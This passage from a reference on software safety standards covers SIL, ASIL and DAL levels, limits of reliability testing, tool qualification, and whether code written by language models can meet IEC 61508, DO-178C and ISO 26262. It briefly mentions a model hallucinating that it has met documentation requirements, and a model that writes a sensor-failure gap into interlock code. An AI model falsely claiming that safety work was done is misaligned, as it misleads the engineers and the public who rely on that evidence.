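At many plants, designers, operators and maintenance staff look for hazards in a workshop called a HAZOP (hazard and operability study). They go through the plant section by section and ask what would happen if a flow, level or temperature were higher or lower than intended. In the fertiliser reactor, for example, acid could overflow if the level were too high. They then ask what could cause the overflow, how often it could happen, and who would be hurt.

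At this stage the team ignores the safety functions, because counting on an interlock would hide the need for it. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) explains that the team adds safety functions only after comparing the plant's risk with what the company, the regulator or society will accept. Each function gets its own SIL, so one PLC may run both a SIL 1 and a SIL 3 function.

IEC 61508 links each SIL to a range of failure rates. It uses two scales, because some functions wait for an emergency and others work all the time:

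| SIL | Needed less than once a year: chance of failing when needed | Needed more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A chance of 10⁻⁴ is one in 10,000. The two scales differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has roughly 10,000 hours. A function that faces one emergency a year and fails in one of every 10,000 emergencies allows about one accident every 10,000 years, or roughly one every 100 million hours.

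The table stops at SIL 4 because of the limits of current systems. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's next edition, puts those limits at 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour for fairly complex systems. If a plant needs a function to do better than that, Lundteigen advises redesigning the plant. Some industries rule out even SIL 4, although many railway signalling functions meet it.

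### The SIL of the reactor interlock

Assume, as in the earlier calculation, that the plant needs the interlock to prevent an overflow once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. If engineers add a separate shut-off, with its own sensor and valve, that works nine times in ten, the plant will need the interlock only 0.01 times a year.

Suppose also that the company will accept no more than five overflows per million years of operation, or 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Even if any overflow would kill a particular neighbour, that person's risk of death from the tank would be at most five in a million a year. HSE generally regards a risk of one in a million a year as broadly acceptable and one in 10,000 a year as the most an industry may impose on a member of the public.

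The accident rate equals the demand rate multiplied by the chance that the function fails, so:

allowed chance of failure = (5 × 10⁻⁶) ÷ 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ per demand

The interlock may fail no more than once in 2,000 demands, which makes it a SIL 3 function. That allowance covers the level transmitter, the PLC and the valve as well as the program. The program can use only part of it, because valves also stick and sensors drift.

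The hypothetical program from the start of this reference, which keeps the last good reading when the signal fails, would probably miss this target. If the cable were broken during one demand in a hundred, the program would fail at least once in a hundred demands, which is 20 times the target rate.

The result is sensitive to the estimates. Without the separate shut-off, the allowed chance of failure would be 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is SIL 4. With the shut-off, if the acid threatened to overfill the tank only once in a century, the allowed chance would be 5 × 10⁻³, which is SIL 2. An error of a factor of ten in one estimate moves the interlock by one level, and a company that wants to save money has a motive to underestimate the risk. Engineers can also credit the shut-off with a factor of ten only if it is truly separate. If it relied on LT-104 too, one broken cable would disable both protections.

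### Levels for cars and aircraft

ISO 26262 uses three scores instead of a failure rate. Severity runs from S1 for light or moderate injuries to S3 for injuries that are likely to kill. Exposure rises from E1 to E4 the more often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C1, where nearly every driver could avoid the accident, to C3, where many could not.

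Adding the three digits gives the level. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, the carmaker's ordinary quality management is enough. If a steering fault made a car swerve at motorway speed, the scores would be S3, E4 and C3, so the steering function would be ASIL D. If most drivers could easily correct the swerve, the C score would drop to 1 and the level to ASIL B.

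Controllability has no direct equivalent in the interlock calculation, but the 2003 blackout illustrates the idea. FirstEnergy's operators had time to act but received no warning.

In aviation, the level depends on the worst effect that a software failure could have on the aircraft. DO-178C then lists objectives, which are results that the developer has to demonstrate, such as "the source code agrees with the design". It requires someone other than the author to check some of them:

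| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Number needing an independent check | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | 30 | Every condition's effect on each decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of each decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set amount of code |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

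The biggest drop in objectives is between Levels C and D, because at Level D developers test the program against its main requirements but do not have to review the source code. Levels A and B have almost the same objectives, but at Level A independent people have to check many more of them.

### What changes as the level rises

IEC 61508 treats software similarly. It lists techniques for design, coding and testing, and marks each one as recommended or highly recommended at each SIL. A developer who skips a highly recommended technique has to justify the decision. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Ladkin, 2025), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, also counts more than 50 documentation requirements in the standard's software part.

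Test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, shows how the extra work can help. The flawed interlock has one `IF` statement, which updates the stored level when the sensor signal is valid. Tests with a working sensor at level readings of 10%, 50% and 95% run every line, so they satisfy the coverage rule for Level C aircraft software.

They would not satisfy the rule for Level B, because `LT104_OK` is true in every test. A coverage tool would report that no test has tried the false outcome. The current edition of IEC 61508 highly recommends covering both outcomes at SIL 3, the interlock's level. To fill the gap, a tester has to simulate a broken cable and know what the valve should do. The requirement doesn't specify this, so a careful tester would ask the people who wrote it.

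Level A adds a stricter rule, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For the interlock's last line, a level of 50% opens the valve, 10% closes it through the lower limit alone, and 95% closes it through the upper limit alone. The original three tests already cover these cases, so MC/DC would add nothing for such a short program. It is more useful for decisions that combine many conditions.

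Code can have full coverage and still be wrong. If the model had never mentioned `LT104_OK`, the tool would have had no untested outcome to report. A tester in a hurry could also simulate the broken cable, record that the valve stayed open, and mark the test as passed.

Independent checking reduces the risk of somebody approving their own misunderstanding. In the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an independent person may carry out the final safety assessment at SIL 1. At SIL 3 the assessors must come from at least a separate department, and at SIL 4 from a separate organisation. Independent assessors can still share the author's mistake if both rely on the same incomplete requirement.

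### How much testing would prove the figure?

A plant could instead try to prove the interlock's failure rate directly by testing it. If the interlock fails on a fraction *p* of demands, the chance that it passes *n* demands in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᵖⁿ when *p* is small.

Engineers want a run of passes long enough that an interlock this bad would be unlikely to manage it. Call the remaining chance of being fooled α, so that 95% confidence means α = 0.05. Setting e⁻ᵖⁿ equal to α gives:

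*n* = ln(1/α) ÷ *p*

For the interlock, ln(20) is about 3 and *p* is 5 × 10⁻⁴, so the plant needs about 6,000 demands without a failure. Collecting that many from real operation would take 60,000 years with one tank, or 1,200 years with 50, but a simulator that ran one demand a minute could run them in 100 hours.

So 6,000 demands are feasible, provided they represent the conditions the interlock will face in use. If the cable is broken in one real demand in a hundred, a realistic test would include about 60 such cases, and the flawed program would fail them. The same program would pass all 6,000 if the testers simulated only healthy sensors.

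*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table of this kind from IEC 61508. The table uses the strictest figure in each SIL, so it requires 30,000 failure-free demands for SIL 3 at 95% confidence and 460,000 for SIL 4 at 99%.

For software that runs continuously, the required test time becomes impractically long. To show with 99% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once in a billion hours, the formula requires 4.6 billion hours without a failure. That is about 525,000 years for one copy, or 525 years for a thousand copies running at once.

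Aircraft designers have good reason to ask for a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ an hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this rate still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each with its own chance of failing.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a different route. They ask what a person with no prior opinion of a program should believe after it has run for *t₀* hours without failing. The chance that it will run for a further *t* hours is:

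*t₀* ÷ (*t₀* + *t*)

A program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another million is only about one in a thousand. People who already believe the program is excellent can reach a higher figure, but the increase comes from that belief. In one of the paper's examples, an observer who wants an even chance of a million more hours after a 1,000-hour test must have believed before the test that the chance was almost even.

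### Attempts to shorten the tests

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examine several ways to avoid the long testing times needed to demonstrate very high reliability. Their target is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy of a system that only just met this target would run for over a million years before failing, and a test of 10,000 copies would take about 114 years to produce its first failure.

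Developers could instead find and fix faults, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the curve. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of its inputs with one fault removed and on less than 0.1% with six removed. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of running at ten inputs a second. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

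The curve flattens because testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. Littlewood and Strigini examined data from a command and control system. By its 40th failure, the program had run for 22 times its average time to failure at that point, and by its 130th, for 70 times. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. The fault in FirstEnergy's alarm software was of this kind.

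Each repair changes the program and can introduce a worse fault than the one it removed, so engineers who rely only on test statistics have to restart their count of tests from zero.

Faster testing saves time if the system normally gets few inputs, as the interlock does. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program with one input a month could meet their target after 16 days of testing, if each input took a tenth of a second to test. A flight-control program gets ten or more inputs a second in normal use, so testing at that speed would save no time.

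A more promising idea is to have separate teams each write a version of the program, then use the majority output. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million executions, the program runs once a second, and the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. The system would fail about once in 100 million hours if the versions fail independently, but could fail as often as once in 100 hours if they tend to fail on the same inputs.

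In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so separate teams tend to get the same ones wrong. Voting among versions may still make a system safer, but to show that the versions almost never fail together, engineers would need about as much testing as for a single very reliable program.

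### Why standards regulate how people make software

Testing has worked better for hardware than for software because many hardware failures are physical. Valves wear out and wires corrode, so engineers can measure how often that happens and install a spare. Software faults are systematic, so the only randomness is in when the plant produces the conditions that trigger them.

Daniels and Tudor, who work for safety-software companies, argue that even this element of chance is harder to model than the usual formula assumes. The formula treats each run as independent of earlier ones, but many programs store information from one run to the next. If a program mishandled 29 February and started running on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020.

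Daniels and Tudor accept that the formula may suit an interlock that stores nothing. The flawed interlock stores the last good level, so its response to a reading depends on its history. Removing the stored level would make the program safer and the test results easier to interpret.

Since testing cannot prove that a system meets the strictest reliability targets, standards also require indirect evidence. Developers must write down the requirements, limit complexity, follow coding rules, have other people review the work, and trace each requirement to a test. The theory is that people who work this way leave fewer faults, including ones that no practical test would reveal.

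The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 acknowledges that engineers generally cannot put a number on the chance of a systematic failure, but it lets them claim the target failure rate for a safety function if they have met all the standard's requirements. DO-178C does not allow this, and warns that a software level is no basis for assigning a failure rate.

A SIL 3 label on software mostly means that the developers did the work the standard prescribes for SIL 3, not that anyone has observed the software failing less than once in 1,000 demands. One reason for having SILs, according to Lundteigen, is that a failure rate alone would not tell an engineer how to design or review a program.

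### Do the process rules work?

Littlewood and Strigini doubt that good practice can justify such strong claims. They found little quantitative evidence of success for most development methods, and even a perfect record would be limited evidence. If a method has succeeded in all *n* projects so far and nobody had a prior opinion of it, the chance that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next project still has a one in twelve chance of failing.

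That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the next project resembles the others. It also assumes that the first ten are known to have succeeded, but confirming a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour could take decades of use. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the aviation guidelines of the time "fall far short of providing the assurance needed".

IEC's 2025 draft describes its rules on systematic faults as based on "experience and judgement" from industry, and IEC does not claim to have better evidence. This is a reasonable way to write a standard when nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would need hundreds of similar projects, half of them following the rules, and years of counting their failures. But the precise numbers in the SIL table can make readers trust the judgement behind them more than they should.

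By 2022, airlines had used software developed under DO-178C or its predecessor, DO-178B, for nearly 30 years, and about 27,000 commercial jets were in service. Daniels and Tudor reply that, in that time, nobody had attributed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to such software failing to meet its requirements.

This is better evidence than Littlewood and Strigini had in 1993. If each jet flies 2,500 hours a year, a fleet of that size would fly a billion hours in about 15 years. By the formula for test length, a billion hours without an accident would show with 95% confidence that such accidents occur fewer than three times per billion hours. The estimate is rough because the fleet was smaller in the early years and some older aircraft used software written to earlier rules. The record also leaves out failures that did not destroy an aircraft, and Daniels and Tudor acknowledge that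 software contributed to some in-flight upsets.

Aviation's good safety record doesn't show which rules help prevent accidents. Airliners also have backup systems, trained pilots and strict regulators, and manufacturers tend to reuse designs that have worked before. The accident figures might be much the same even if half of DO-178C's objectives contributed nothing. The record also doesn't show that IEC 61508 works equally well in a fertiliser plant.

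The defence also has a large exception. Daniels and Tudor describe several accidents in which the software did exactly what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe. At Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway after its braking systems deployed late, because the software first required the aircraft's weight to press on both main wheels. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software pushed the nose down after a sensor failed, as its requirements specified.

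The reactor interlock has the same kind of flaw. Process rules are good at making a program match its specification, but less reliable at revealing omissions in the specification. Daniels and Tudor call requirements the weak link in aviation software and want engineers to concentrate on improving them.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because both accept that testing cannot establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour before a system enters service. Daniels and Tudor think experience in service has since shown that the rules work. Littlewood and Strigini accept that good practice might achieve such a rate, but say nobody would know until after very extensive use. A plant installing a new kind of control system would not yet have that evidence.

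One cautious approach is to cap the reliability anyone may claim for software, however carefully its developers worked. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft guidance for Britain's nuclear industry from 1991, under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further protection a reactor needed had to come from something else. The fertiliser plant's interlock is allowed to fail once in 2,000 demands, partly because the separate shut-off provides some of the protection.

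### The next edition of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is close to its first full revision since 2010. IEC registered the final text of the software part for formal approval in June 2026, according to its project record. The vote on the general requirements closed on 13 November, but IEC (2026) still listed that part as in development. The 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Until then, the 2010 edition remains in force.

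The new edition keeps the SIL bands but sets minimum levels of independence for more kinds of checking. According to IEC, it also gives more detail on how competent the people involved must be, and revises the annex on evidence that software is "proven in use" with new explanations and examples. The 2010 version of that annex contains the table of failure-free demands that Daniels and Tudor criticise. The software part of IEC's 2025 draft has a mandatory annex on how far developers can trust the tools they use to make a program.

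## How do safety standards treat code written by a machine?

Safety standards already have rules for tools that produce code, because machines have written code for critical systems for decades. Programmers almost always write in a language such as C, and a tool called a compiler translates their work into the machine code that a processor runs. Aircraft, cars and chemical plants all depend on that translation.

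Under those rules, a team can come to trust such code in two ways. It can qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that the tool is reliable enough for its output to need less checking. Or it can treat the tool as untrustworthy and check everything it produces. Language models are hard to qualify, so teams that use them have to check the output. Engineers disagree about whether checking the output is enough.

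### Compilers and diagram-based generators

Some tools start from a more abstract description than a compiler does. For example, an engineer can draw a controller as a diagram of connected blocks, test it in a simulator, and use a code generator to turn it into C. MISRA (2025), a consortium that publishes widely used coding rules for critical software, compares code generation to compiling because both translate a high-level description into a lower-level one.

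A generator can still produce bad C, perhaps because the user chose the wrong settings or the generator has a fault. MISRA therefore says engineers can apply similar criteria to generated and handwritten code. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, also requires back-to-back testing, in which engineers give the diagram and the generated code the same test inputs and check that the results are comparable.

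SCADE generates C code from diagrams for aircraft and other critical systems. Ansys, which sells SCADE, says in *Your Guide to Implementing DO-178C Standard* that the tool is qualified at the highest safety levels of the aviation standard. A team that uses a qualified generator must still make sure the diagram is right, but it can skip some of the work of comparing the C code with the diagram.

CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France, comes with a mathematical proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the original C program should. The proof covers programs whose behaviour the C language fully defines. A separate program has checked every step of the proof.

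Neither tool would have protected the fertiliser plant from the flawed interlock, which keeps using the last good level reading when the sensor's cable breaks. If an engineer drew that logic in SCADE, SCADE would generate C that kept the old level, CompCert would compile it into machine code that did the same, and the tank would overflow. A qualified translator guarantees only that the translation is faithful, so somebody else has to make sure the original design is safe.

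### What random testing found in C compilers

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), by Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah, describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs to test compilers. Nobody knows what a random program should output, so the researchers compiled each one with several compilers, ran the results, and compared a number calculated from the program's final data. If the numbers differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Csmith had to avoid code whose behavior the C language leaves undefined, because correct compilers can produce different results for it.

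Over three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and, worse, silently produced wrong machine code for others.

CompCert also had wrong-code bugs at first. Six were in its front end, which the proof did not then cover. In one, a function compared −1 with the result of a yes-or-no test, which is always 0 or 1. −1 is smaller, but CompCert's code gave the opposite answer. Two more bugs involved a number too large for the 16 bits available in a PowerPC processor instruction. The proof covered that step, but its description of the processor left out the limit. The assembler, a separate tool, rejected the bad instruction before it could run.

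CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. By early 2011, the researchers had tested the development version for about six years of processor time without finding a wrong-code error. It was the only compiler they tested in which they found none. The proof clearly worked, but it covered only parts of the compiler and depended on how accurately people had described the processor.

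Companies nevertheless used ordinary compilers for critical software throughout this period. Aircraft makers usually don't qualify their compilers. They test the compiled program, so the tests that catch programmers' mistakes may also catch compiler bugs that affect its behaviour. For the most critical software, they also look for machine code they can't trace back to the source. Using an unqualified code-writing tool and checking its output is therefore normal practice.

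### How the standards grade tools

The aviation rules for qualifying software tools are in DO-330, a companion to DO-178C. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that a tool needs qualification when an organisation wants to rely on its output without fully verifying it manually. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, says the committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage the use of tools that are at least as dependable as the manual work they replace, since tools may do some analyses more reliably than people.

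Three criteria describe what a tool could do wrong. Together with the level of the aircraft software, from D up to A, they determine a tool qualification level (TQL), of which TQL-1 is the strictest. The table combines figures from Rapita Systems and Pothon:

| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: produces part of the aircraft software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
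| Criterion 2: could miss an error, and the team also drops or reduces other checks because of it | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A program that checks code against a style guide meets criterion 3. A tool that proves the code has certain properties meets criterion 2 if the team drops some tests because of the proof. Pothon explains the difference by describing DO-178C as a series of filters, each of which catches some errors. A team that removes a filter because of a tool needs more confidence in that tool.

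At TQL-5, the user has to write down what the tool must do for this project and show that it does so. TQL-4 also requires a description of all the tool's functions, including those the user doesn't need, and a check that the tool matches the description. At the strictest levels, qualifying a tool is much like certifying aircraft software. It includes reviewing the tool's design and code and measuring how much of the code the tests run.

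IEC 61508 has three classes. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, a talk by an engineer at the testing company UL, summarises them:

- T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that contributes to the running code.
- T2 tools, such as those that measure test coverage, can miss an error but cannot put one into the code.
- T3 tools, such as optimising compilers, produce something that does contribute to the running code.

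For a T3 tool, the developer needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. Every new version needs qualification again.

ISO 26262 assesses a tool together with the checks around it, using two scores that Siemens describes. Tool impact is TI1 if there is a good argument that the tool could neither introduce nor miss an error, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if the team has high confidence that the tool's errors would be prevented or caught, TD2 if it has medium confidence, and TD3 in all other cases. A tool with TI1 or TD1 gets tool confidence level 1 (TCL1). A TI2 tool gets TCL2 if its detection score is TD2, and TCL3 if it is TD3. Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* explains that TCL2 and TCL3 require formal qualification and TCL1 does not.

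### Where a language model fits

Suppose a model drafts flight-control code for Level A. The draft becomes part of the aircraft software and could contain an error, so the model meets criterion 1. If the team wants to skip any required check because it trusts the model, the model must be qualified at TQL-1. If people or qualified tools carry out every check, the model needs no qualification. A model that only reviews code meets criterion 3 and needs TQL-5. If the team skips other checks because of those reviews, the model meets criterion 2 instead.

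Under IEC 61508, a model that writes the code for a reactor interlock is a T3 tool, the same class as a compiler. A model that reviews that code or writes tests for it is a T2 tool.

A model that helps to write the requirements is harder to classify. EL-Sayed lists requirements tools that generate no code as an example of T1, and criticises the standard because it requires no qualification or risk analysis of T1 tools, even when their errors could affect safety. Omitting those checks may be harmless for a program that stores and numbers requirements. But if a model drafted the interlock's requirements and left out the broken cable, the tank could overflow just as it would if the model had left the cable out of the code. An assessor could reasonably say that such a model contributes indirectly to the running code and belongs in T3.

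Plant engineers also have to follow the manual for their controller. Rockwell Automation's *Application Development and Testing* says that the company's programming software is certified under the tool clause of IEC 61508, and that anyone who uses another tool must provide additional justification. An engineer who pastes a chatbot's code into Rockwell's certified editor would need to justify using the chatbot, because the editor's certificate does not cover where the code came from.

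Under ISO 26262, a model that writes steering code gets a tool impact rating of TI2 because it could introduce an error. Its confidence level then depends on how likely the carmaker is to catch such errors.

### Why a language model is hard to qualify

In *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, a talk from a company that sells AI tools to aerospace firms, Seres (2025) calls DO-330's qualification levels "currently not feasible" for language models. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) predicts that AI code generation will need the strictest category of qualification because the code might have bugs.

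The most serious obstacle is that nobody can write down what a language model should produce for every request. The definition of C and the processor's manual define what a compiler may do with any valid program, so Yang and colleagues could call a compiler wrong without knowing what the program was for. A request in ordinary language has no such definition, so two models could fill the gap in the interlock's requirement in opposite ways without either breaking a rule in its documentation.

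DO-330's requirement to describe every function of a tool is just as hard to meet for a general-purpose model, which can write PLC code, poems and tax advice. Pothon says that a tool's developer must identify and analyse functions nobody asked for. The developer of a compiler may find a few of these, but the list for a language model would be endless.

Charrier (2026), an engineer at the software company Wind River, says in the talk *AI-Based Tooling* that probabilistic results don't really fit the predictability expected in qualification. A team that runs a model on its own computers can reduce this problem by making the output repeatable, as explained earlier. Repeatable output would make the model easier to test, but the model could also make the same mistake every time. Testing one request would still reveal little about how the model handles a slightly different one.

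New model versions are another obstacle. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes qualification as slow and expensive, and calls on regulators to look for lighter ways to requalify a model after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task. The supplier of a commercial model may replace it within months. A company could download an open model and never update it, as some companies do with old compilers, but it would then miss any improvements, including ones that make the generated code safer.

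Assessors could not review a language model as they review a compiler, even with unlimited time. They can read a compiler's source code and trace each part to a requirement. A language model's behaviour comes mostly from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody chose any of them to meet a requirement. Coverage measurements don't help either, because the program that runs the model is short and almost any request exercises nearly all of it. A single request could therefore reach full coverage without providing any evidence that the model behaves correctly.

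The tools used to make the model might need qualification too. *FTP1009 Rev 6*, from FAS, a forum for users of the aviation software standards, says that at TQL-1 to TQL-4, tools used to develop or verify another tool also need qualification if nobody verifies their output. For a language model, that could include the training software and the automatic graders that rewarded it for working code.

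These obstacles are much smaller for a model with a narrow task. Charrier asks whether anyone could estimate how many false alarms and missed errors an AI tool would produce. That is nearly impossible for a general-purpose code generator, but if a model only flags one kind of coding mistake, a team could test it on thousands of examples and count both. Such a model might one day reach TQL-5, although the count would be reliable only for code similar to the examples.

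### How strong checks can replace qualification

Under ISO 26262, carmakers can use a model without formally qualifying it if their checks are good enough for a score of TD1. The model then gets TCL1, regardless of how it works internally. The score applies to one use of the tool, so the same model might need no qualification at a company that tests the generated code thoroughly, but be unusable at one that doesn't.

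The IEC seems to be moving toward a similar approach. EL-Sayed describes a draft of the next edition of IEC 61508 that grades the confidence required in a tool from 1 to 4, based on how much the tool affects safety and whether later checks would catch its errors. If the interlock's SIL 3 rating gives a model that writes its code an impact grade of 3, the required confidence is grade 3 when nobody checks for the model's errors, but only grade 1 when checks on the code itself catch them.

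At grade 3, the draft highly recommends six kinds of evidence, including a specification of the tool and proof that its makers worked in a way that avoids systematic faults. These would be hard to supply for any language model. At grade 1, it highly recommends only a plan for using the tool and its user documentation, which are easy to supply for a language model. The final edition may set different grades.

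TD1 is difficult to justify because a team has to know what kinds of mistake the tool can make before it can claim to catch them. A compiler only translates, so its mistakes show up as differences between the source and the result, and back-to-back testing can reveal many of them. When a model works from a written request, an engineer first has to build something to run alongside the code for comparison.

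A language model also determines behavior that a compiler takes from the source code. The model that wrote the interlock determined what the valve should do when the cable breaks, which a person writing source code for a compiler would already have decided or overlooked. Tests based on the same requirements therefore could not justify TD1, however many the team ran. The team would also need a check that started from the hazard, such as having someone ask how the tank could overfill and then disconnect the sensor.

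Human review may offer less protection than it seems to. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested whether programmers could judge postconditions, statements of what must be true after a piece of code has run. They were much worse at recognising incorrect postconditions than correct ones, and were highly confident in both cases. Explanatory comments didn't reliably help, and vague ones may have made their judgments worse. A carmaker that justifies TD1 only by having an engineer read everything should measure how many planted errors its engineers find.

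### Can AI-written code satisfy the standards?

In July 2025 a member of a mailing list for safety engineers asked how they could protect the public when language models were, in his view, inevitably replacing ordinary code in critical systems. Ladkin, a computer safety specialist, replied that this was not the industry he knew. If you ask whether code "developed" by a language model can satisfy IEC 61508, ISO 26262 or DO-178C, he wrote, "the quick answer is 'no'". He added that a model might hallucinate that it had met the dozens of documentation requirements in IEC 61508, but no human would take that claim seriously. As far as he knew, none of the standards provided for such code.

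Ladkin is right about code that goes straight from a model into a plant. Most of the evidence the standards require concerns work done around the code, such as hazard analyses, reviews and tests, and a model's statement that somebody did this work is not evidence that they did. But his argument is weaker against a team that uses a model for a first draft and then does this work itself. The standards may not mention language models, but IEC 61508 has rules for any tool that contributes to the code, and those rules don't require a person to type it.

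The newest documents on AI and safety do little to settle this, because they mostly cover models embedded in systems. IEC's draft of the next software part of IEC 61508 has no AI requirements of its own. Its scope refers readers to the ISO/IEC document described earlier, TR 5469, and to the newer TS 22440 series. Ladkin describes TS 22440 as an attempt to set out how neural networks can be used safely inside critical systems. A generated PLC program, unlike an embedded model, is ordinary readable software, so the ordinary rules apply to it. TS 22440 may also address AI tools. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from a project on using Linux in safety-related systems, says the draft series has an appendix on classifying and qualifying them.

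People who accept AI-written code usually argue that assessors should judge the code and its evidence, regardless of who or what wrote it. Qt's *Axivion for AI-Powered Workflows*, an advertisement for a code checker, says the tool treats AI-generated and human-written code identically. *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges* (Rozenau, 2025) reports that MISRA also holds code from language models to the same rules as code from people, with static analysis (automatic checks that don't run the code), peer review and unit tests. Rozenau's company, Parasoft, also sells tools for this work.

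MISRA has separate, more lenient guidelines for code from diagram-based generators. Jill Britton of the toolmaker Perforce told Flaherty, in *MISRA-C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C*, that they cover code no human ever reads or modifies. The leniency is mainly due to this, not to trust in the generators, since rules against names that confuse the letter l with the digit 1 are pointless when nobody reads the code. People do need to read a language model's code, so those rules should apply to it in full. Rozenau adds that a language model lacks the deterministic guarantees of a diagram-based generator, which is another reason to deny its code the same exemptions.

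An assistant built by Amazon Web Services and the car-parts maker AUMOVIO shows how to treat human and machine-written code equally in practice. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes its separate commands for generating, editing and verifying code. Coding agents usually decide when to run a check, but here the developer can run one at any time, on any code. The researchers argue that a model is badly placed to judge whether its own code needs a closer look, and that safety-critical practice solves this by having someone else control the check. In a two-week pilot with nine developers, the verify command was the most popular of the three, and developers also used it on their own code.

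The same project found a problem with judging all code by one checker. The AI-written C broke fewer of the checker's rules than C that AUMOVIO's engineers had written for real products, but Zinovyeva and colleagues concluded that the AI's code was not really better. Their checker looks for patterns in the text, such as a missing test for a null pointer, and cannot follow data through a program. Its rules were also included in the model's instructions. The reactor interlock would also pass an automatic checker, because its problem is a decision and not a forbidden pattern.

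IEC 61508 lists 16 properties that safe software should have, including completeness, predictability and freedom from faults. These are supposed to result from more than 200 requirements on how people develop the software. In *Can AI Code Be Safe?*, the chipmaker Analog Devices asks whether that will still be possible when AI generates the software, and leaves the question open.

Existing safety standards will work only in part for code written by a machine. Many of their requirements, including those on testing, documentation and version control, work the same way for any author. Others are useful because they make the author think. An engineer who has to write a detailed design before the code may notice halfway through that the design doesn't cover a broken cable. A model can write both the design and the code in a minute, and the design may just describe what the code was going to do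 anyway. The complete paperwork would then be weaker evidence of safety than the same paperwork from an engineer.

Most of the 2025 and 2026 sources that describe current practice take a position between Ladkin's and the toolmakers'. Charrier wants a human in the loop until someone updates the qualification standard. Seres accepts unqualified models if the team labels and traces all their output and records who has reviewed it. Without labels, a reviewer may assume that a colleague thought carefully about a line that nobody has considered. Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, a paper for the vehicle engineers' society SAE, see both substantial benefits and a significant source of risk in language models. They sort uses of the models by how independently the model acts, how much its output matters, and how easily people can inspect the result. A 20-line interlock drafted at an engineer's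 request would give the model little independence and be easy to inspect, though its output would matter a great deal. An agent that changes hundreds of files overnight would raise concerns on all three criteria.

### Should AI-written code face a stricter bar?

People living near the fertiliser plant would find an acid release equally unacceptable whether a person or a machine wrote the faulty code, so the acceptable failure rate should be the same for both. The amount of checking needed to reach that rate may differ.

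Suppose the plant wants no more than one interlock in 10,000 to enter service with a serious flaw. The share of flaws that its checks can afford to miss is:

allowed share missed = 0.0001 ÷ share of drafts with a flaw

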